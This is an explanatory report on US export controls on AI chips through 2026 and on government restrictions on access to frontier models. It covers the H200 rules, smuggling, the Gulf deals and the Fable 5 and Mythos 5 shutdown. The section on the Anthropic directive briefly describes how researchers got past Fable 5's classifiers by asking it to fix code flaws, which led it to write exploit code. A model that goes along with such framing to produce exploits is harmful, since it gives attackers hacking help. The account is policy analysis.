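The Trump administration kept most restrictions on selling AI chips to China but abandoned the plan to ration them in most other countries. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers, and would write a replacement. No replacement appeared, and on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

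In the meantime BIS went back to the older licence requirements. Sellers still needed permission to send advanced chips to China, to other countries under arms embargoes, and to a second group that included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Most other countries were free to buy. Poland, which had protested about its place in the middle tier, no longer faced a cap, and neither did Malaysia.

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even if their offices were elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had folded that requirement into a new worldwide one, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older one had lapsed too. A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older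 requirement still applied. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may by then have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences. Confusion over a legal text would have let them do this without smuggling.

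### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump was touring the Gulf the week BIS dropped the tiers. On 15 May 2025 he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would lead the work with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre.

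The two governments did not publish the number of chips. According to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the UAE's unvalidated buyers to a combined 50,000 or so H100s over three years, or twice that with a government agreement.

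In return, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. It also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, although Fortune (2025) put the UAE's annual output at roughly $540 billion.

Senate Democrats called the Gulf deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied in June that allies could buy chips if approved American companies ran them. The first licences for the UAE met that condition, covering data centres run by American companies and not including G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

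The condition did not last long. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip with at least twice the H100's TPP, the official measure of an AI chip's computing power. Each allowance therefore equalled about 80,000 H100s or more. Earlier that month Trump had said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States".

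The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clear plan for exports to the Gulf. Other governments would then know how to qualify, which Poland had been unable to find out under the tiers.

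The UAE got a more permanent arrangement in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, removed the country from two American lists of destinations of concern, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons. It also moved the UAE into a group of mostly close allies, although the UAE belongs to none of the four main supplier regimes. BIS cited the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

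The promotion did not open the whole country to AI chips. A buyer needs no licence only if it and every end user are on an approved list, which has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by that April date or apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

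BIS now ranks individual companies as well as countries, which avoids the crudeness of the Diffusion Rule's uniform caps. But officials have almost complete discretion, because they judge each company on "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", including its compliance record. An applicant can't tell in advance how much its government's investments will count.

Saudi Arabia got no equivalent rule, and its companies still need licences. Humain had announced plans to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain's October 2026 expansion was for 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer. At about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment,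 84 megawatts is enough for roughly 40,000 chips.

### Exporting whole AI systems

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, through which the government chooses AI exports to promote, rather than deciding which to refuse as export officials normally do. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

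Exports in a package still require any licence they would otherwise need. They are fairly safe to sell by the standards of the 1976 Bucy report, because the customer gets working equipment but not the knowledge to make it. The customer would depend on American suppliers for replacements and updates, which the administration regards as an advantage.

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the AI supply chain. The first governments to sign its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026, and the EU and several European governments followed that June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Members say they will cooperate in areas ranging from critical minerals to chips and data centres, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive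 technology. The declaration is not legally binding and does not give anyone a right to chips.

European governments signed on to Pax Silica while Washington was restricting their access to the most capable American AI models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join and use American technology where they could, but "build around what we can't". This hedging was similar to that of European satellite makers, who redesigned their products after 1999 to avoid American parts.

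### From the H20 to the H200

US policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip it had designed to fit just inside the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies. In July officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

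Taking a share of sales was new in American export control and legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, so the legal question hardly mattered in practice. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the three months to October 2025.

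In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had normally refused such exports, but would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The earlier rules did not take into account memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from memory.

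| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused |

Officials evidently set the limit to fit existing products, as they had with computers in 2000. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, so the limit for China rose a long way in nine months.

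A seller has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Production for China must not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number of that chip shipped to American customers.
- The buyer must screen its customers so that forbidden users can't rent the chips.
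- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export.

The cap is half of past American purchases, so it does little to limit exports of a chip that American companies have already bought in bulk. The testing condition lets the government collect Trump's 25 percent. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and those sent to the United States for testing can incur a 25 percent import duty that Trump proclaimed alongside the rule. Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid the duty, but BIS still normally refuses exports to China from abroad, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

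US approval did not guarantee sales to China. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told H200s were not allowed into the country. The US government was still approving deals late in the year, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (20 November 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips in other countries. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats large-scale renting much like a sale. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports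 that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. Computing power is significant if the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s (at 15,832 TPP each) or 333 B200s.

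This threshold is low, at less than half the 1,700 H100s that a small buyer could have bought each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. At typical efficiency, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the same rule associated with a frontier model. But they could have fully trained DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months, since DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s.

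Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, those networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Singapore, each site is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, their total TPP is 15.8 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence. The rule is another attempt to count clusters of computers, which CoCom's successors never found a workable way to do.

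The control still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre in Brazil starts with local customers and later rents enough chips to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The control also applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

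Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps depend on them, and a ban could have disrupted services that millions of people use. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption relies on customers being honest about their work and operators checking it. The Bucy task force distrusted end-use promises for the same reason.

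The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. Investigators had found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made AI chips for Huawei through another Chinese customer. Factories must presume that some advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and its control on model weights. It kept the provision that extends American controls worldwide to AI chips made abroad with American technology. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

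### Five partners with a new licence requirement

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Several of these countries are American partners. Thailand is a treaty ally, Brazil is a designated major non-NATO ally, and Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

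Companies based in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports regularly on the shipments. Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American companies may well be easier for BIS to monitor and punish. But the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, and a government in one of the five countries could reasonably suspect that this was part of its purpose, as French officials suspected during the Cold War. Renting to Chinese customers above the threshold still requires a licence, whoever runs the data centre.

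| Buyer or user | Treatment at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company in China | Case by case up to the H200 class; normally refused above it |
| Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Normally refused |
| Data centre renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed |
| Local company in the five added countries | Licence needed |
| American company in the five added countries | No licence; exporter reports |
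| Approved company or agency in the UAE | No licence |
| Company in Saudi Arabia | Licence needed |
| Local company in Poland, India or Switzerland | No licence in most cases |

Eighteen months after dropping the tiers, the administration had again sorted buyers into groups, but without Biden's numerical caps. Stan reports that the administration also threatened import restrictions and further licence rules for countries that tolerate evasion, so the groups may change.

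### How many chips leaked

In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the researchers had to infer the total from press reports, advertisements and other traces of the trade. At the time, BIS had one export control officer for the whole of South-East Asia.

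Analysts thought that in 2024 Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s, the chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Measured by TPP, these equal about 150,000 H100s. If the middle estimate of smuggled chips is right and most of them were H100s or similar, smuggling supplied roughly as much training power that year as legal H20 sales.

Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which investigators suspected contained Nvidia chips.
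- In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company. A Houston firm and its owner pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The indictment alleges a scheme to divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth.

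The alleged smuggling deals have grown larger, and they involve established suppliers as well as people carrying goods in suitcases. But prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, and the value of a company's purchases doesn't measure how much reached China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could be an even larger case. Reports describe $12 billion in deals between it and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). In late November the United States was preparing to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Arab News (*US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says*, 2026). BIS had added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen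 Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

### Chinese chips, computing power and models

The controls have most clearly affected how many chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts expected several times as many, largely because Huawei had stockpiled parts from TSMC before the controls stopped it. One estimate was that Huawei had stockpiled more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon from which it assembles its chips.

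Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, calculated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and about 2 percent as much in 2027. He combined production estimates with each chip's performance. The forecast depends on secret factory yields, but only a very large error would close the gap. Without ASML's best lithography machines, Chinese factories need extra steps to print small circuits, and more of their chips come out faulty. They also lack a large domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory.

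The gap in installed computing power is smaller, since China has bought, rented and smuggled American chips. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, used public information on more than 500 AI supercomputers to estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose what they own.

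The gap between models is smaller still. Epoch AI also compared when the best American and Chinese models reached the same score on an index of many tests. It found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

The delay is shorter than a fivefold difference in computing power might suggest because laboratories can learn from published research, train their own models on the outputs of American ones and write more efficient software. Matching a result also takes far less computing power than reaching it first. Having less computing power may matter more for how many people can use a model at once and how many experiments researchers can run, which test scores don't measure.

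These figures can't show how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, so his statement is good evidence that the controls were a burden, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, they delayed the company's models.

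### Whether sales give leverage or build a rival

Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Because engineers are slow to switch chips, sales to China deprive Huawei of customers, revenue and the feedback it needs to improve. They also pay for Nvidia's research. China supplied about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

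Opponents reply that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else, and that sales would supply it while Huawei still can't. On this view the H200 would not replace Chinese chips, because Chinese companies want every chip they can get. Forgoing sales to China also costs Nvidia less than it seems to when production can't keep up with orders from elsewhere. BIS seems to have accepted part of this argument, since its January rule requires sellers to show that exports won't delay American orders.

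The value of the leverage depends largely on whether anyone could use it. The United States could pressure South Korea in the 1970s and Turkey in 2019 because both still needed American fuel, parts or deliveries. A chip keeps working for years after its owner falls out with the supplier, so threatening to stop sales affects only the next generation of chips. China's government also understands the risk of dependence. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, which suggests that it would buy American chips for as long as they were useful while continuing to build its own industry, a goal it had set years before the 2022 controls.

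Renting out chips gives a supplier much more leverage than selling them, because an operator can cut off a customer the same day and see roughly how much computing power the customer uses. Yet the November rule restricts renting to Chinese companies at a fairly low level, while the January rule allows them to own H200s outright. This is partly because overseas data centres can offer Blackwell chips, which BIS won't let Nvidia sell to China. But for H200-class chips, the administration's policy is backwards, because it is more willing to let China own the chips than to let Chinese companies rent them from an operator who could cut off access.

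The leverage argument is stronger in the Gulf. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia makes advanced chips, American companies run many of the data centres, and both governments want regular deliveries of newer chips. The main danger there is that chips or access to them will pass to China. Officials can reduce that risk with inspections and reports.

The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better than the changing rules on chips. They have kept Huawei's output low. If Huawei could make millions of chips equivalent to the H200, the decision on whether to sell the H200 to China would matter much less. If Chinese companies learn to build comparable lithography machines, the machine controls will no longer limit Huawei's output, and officials would have to reconsider both sets of controls.

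## Access to frontier AI models as a controlled export, 2026

Until 2026, American export controls on AI dealt mainly with chips. Officials issued a control on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. A customer abroad could use an American model over the internet if the developer allowed it. In June 2026, the US government began treating that kind of use as an export.

The change followed the arrival of models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced one called Mythos and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. By June the project included health care, power and water providers and had members in more than 15 countries, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a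 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Until then, a private company had largely decided which foreign organisations could use the model.

### Ranking models by capability

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the category "covered frontier model". A model qualifies if it reaches a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmark, and the NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials.

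The order also called for a voluntary framework for releasing these models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

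Earlier controls on AI used measures that a company could calculate, such as a chip's total processing performance (TPP) or the number of operations used to train a model. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, as DeepSeek's V3 model showed, whereas a benchmark tests for the dangerous ability directly. But an AI developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered, while a machine tool maker can look up the accuracy limit on a published list. The benchmark also tests only cyber capability, so the control would not cover a model that was dangerous in another way, such as one that could help design a pathogen.

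Some secrecy is reasonable because a published test would show adversaries which attacks worry the NSA. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the chip export limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that companies know which models to submit without seeing the tests.

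The administration has kept its framework for testing AI models secret, along with the tests themselves. In early August it announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than a dozen AI companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (Gao, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. The framework covers only closed models, and officials told the companies that they would not ask to test open-weight ones for now. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials were still refusing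 to release information about it.

The European Union also claims a right of access to powerful models, but under a published law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a figure any developer can calculate. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points to Articles 91 and 92, which let the EU's AI Office demand documents and test models, either itself or through independent experts. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

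RUSI accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to want access, but objects that the American threshold is secret and that the order puts one government ahead of every other country. The EU's rules were clearer in mid-2026, but the EU lacked the access to models that the US government had. A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly, and GPT-4 had probably passed the EU's by 2023. RUSI notes that AI companies are reluctant to let the AI Office in because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it.

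### The Anthropic directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of these safeguards. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

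On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using two of its models without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced it was switching off both models for every customer. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

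The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials regularly send these letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific Chinese buyers. This letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented. The government did not publish it, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg published the text four days later. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and the press.

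Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and all of them could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the response seemed "way out of line", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it chose the reviewer. But if a Chinese model can write the same exploit, keeping Fable from foreigners achieves very little.

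The government could reply that if Amazon found one bypass within days, someone would probably find a worse one. Anthropic itself expected people to eventually discover a "universal" jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Even so, banning foreign nationals was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
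|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US institutions, with talks on foreign partners continuing |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners included major companies and government agencies, and that their foreign employees could also use the model. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

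The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with them and provide computing power for their research. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

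Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The first criterion amounts to a foreign availability test. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on it, since weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would give officials better evidence than a company's assurances or a competitor's warnings, but the companies drafting it sell the models that officials would use it to assess.

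### Is using a model an export?

To defend the 12 June letter in court, the Commerce Department would have to show that an AI model is something it can control, and that letting someone use the model over the internet counts as exporting it. Lawyers have raised serious doubts about both claims.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which let officials bypass the slow process that had produced so few controls. The other was a rule on items that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services could plausibly misuse these models, but nobody had ever used that rule to require a licence for every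 foreign person regardless of country.

Under export rules, information counts as "technology" only if it is required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item for Mythos or Fable. The letter would also be the department's first control on a model itself, since the 2025 entry covered only weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, and most of what people ask them is unrelated to controlled items.

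The claim that remote use is an export is harder to defend. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights or the source code. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

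The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of accounts. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving access to the model starts to look like giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules already deal with a similar case. Releasing a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

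The comparison to reverse engineering is good but imperfect, because distillation may help a competitor much more than reverse engineering usually does. But a lawyer who asks Fable to draft a contract isn't distilling it. The distillation argument supports limits on bulk use or on particular companies much better than a ban on nearly every foreigner. The government has a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since they do receive the technology.

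Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model on a remote server, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access to the model and left the court much less to decide. Similarly, in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before a higher court could rule.

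Officials have other ways to restrict a model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits using the temporary codes it keeps for items without a permanent entry, so that all developers would know which models were restricted. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In its November 2026 rule on rented chips, BIS avoided the problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for their rental.

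### Approval without a licensing law

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Officials agreed to a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

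Trump's order had ruled out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Yet the left-leaning Center for American Progress concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

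That description fits the events of June and July. Anthropic had to withdraw a product even though government testers had examined its safeguards before the launch, and two weeks later OpenAI waited for permission. OpenAI's treatment also weakens the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Still, OpenAI's delay was a milder restriction than Anthropic's recall.

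There is wide agreement that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic supports such a power if Congress creates it and the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review, because a president acting in secret could approve a friendly company's model and block its competitor's. A published rule would reduce that risk, and developers and foreign customers would know what to expect.

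### What allies were offered

When the letter arrived, the EU had just negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and it lost that access within days. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Anthropic's new models while it was still evaluating them. The partners approved on 26 June were all American. In early July it was unclear whether the EU would regain access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide*.

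The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the shutdown. Some of them discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to American models, mainly with Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June, according to three unnamed diplomats who spoke to Reuters. The Financial Times had first reported the plan. One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was talking to its allies. RUSI found that the summit produced nothing conclusive on access.

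Later in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI systems able to cripple governments and businesses were close. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They urged company boards to check that their defences would work in a real attack, and to use AI to strengthen them. At the time, the United States was withholding the most capable defensive model from its four partners.

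The disagreement with Britain resumed in September. Developers had been voluntarily letting the AI Security Institute test models before release. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not submit it to the institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had withheld a model from British testers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

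On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either new or loosely applied, because testers from both governments had worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch.

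On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had relented and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) also relied on the Telegraph. That newspaper is therefore the only source for the reversal, whereas a British official gave some confirmation of the September request.

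The United States exchanges nuclear weapons designs with Britain and lets approved British companies receive much of its defence technology without a licence, so it seems strange that British testers had to wait for a commercial AI model. The delay probably had more to do with the lack of a settled procedure than with distrust of Britain. American disclosure policy sets a limit for each country and each type of military information, but no comparable policy for AI models is public. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still don't know whether the secret framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

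### China's draft controls

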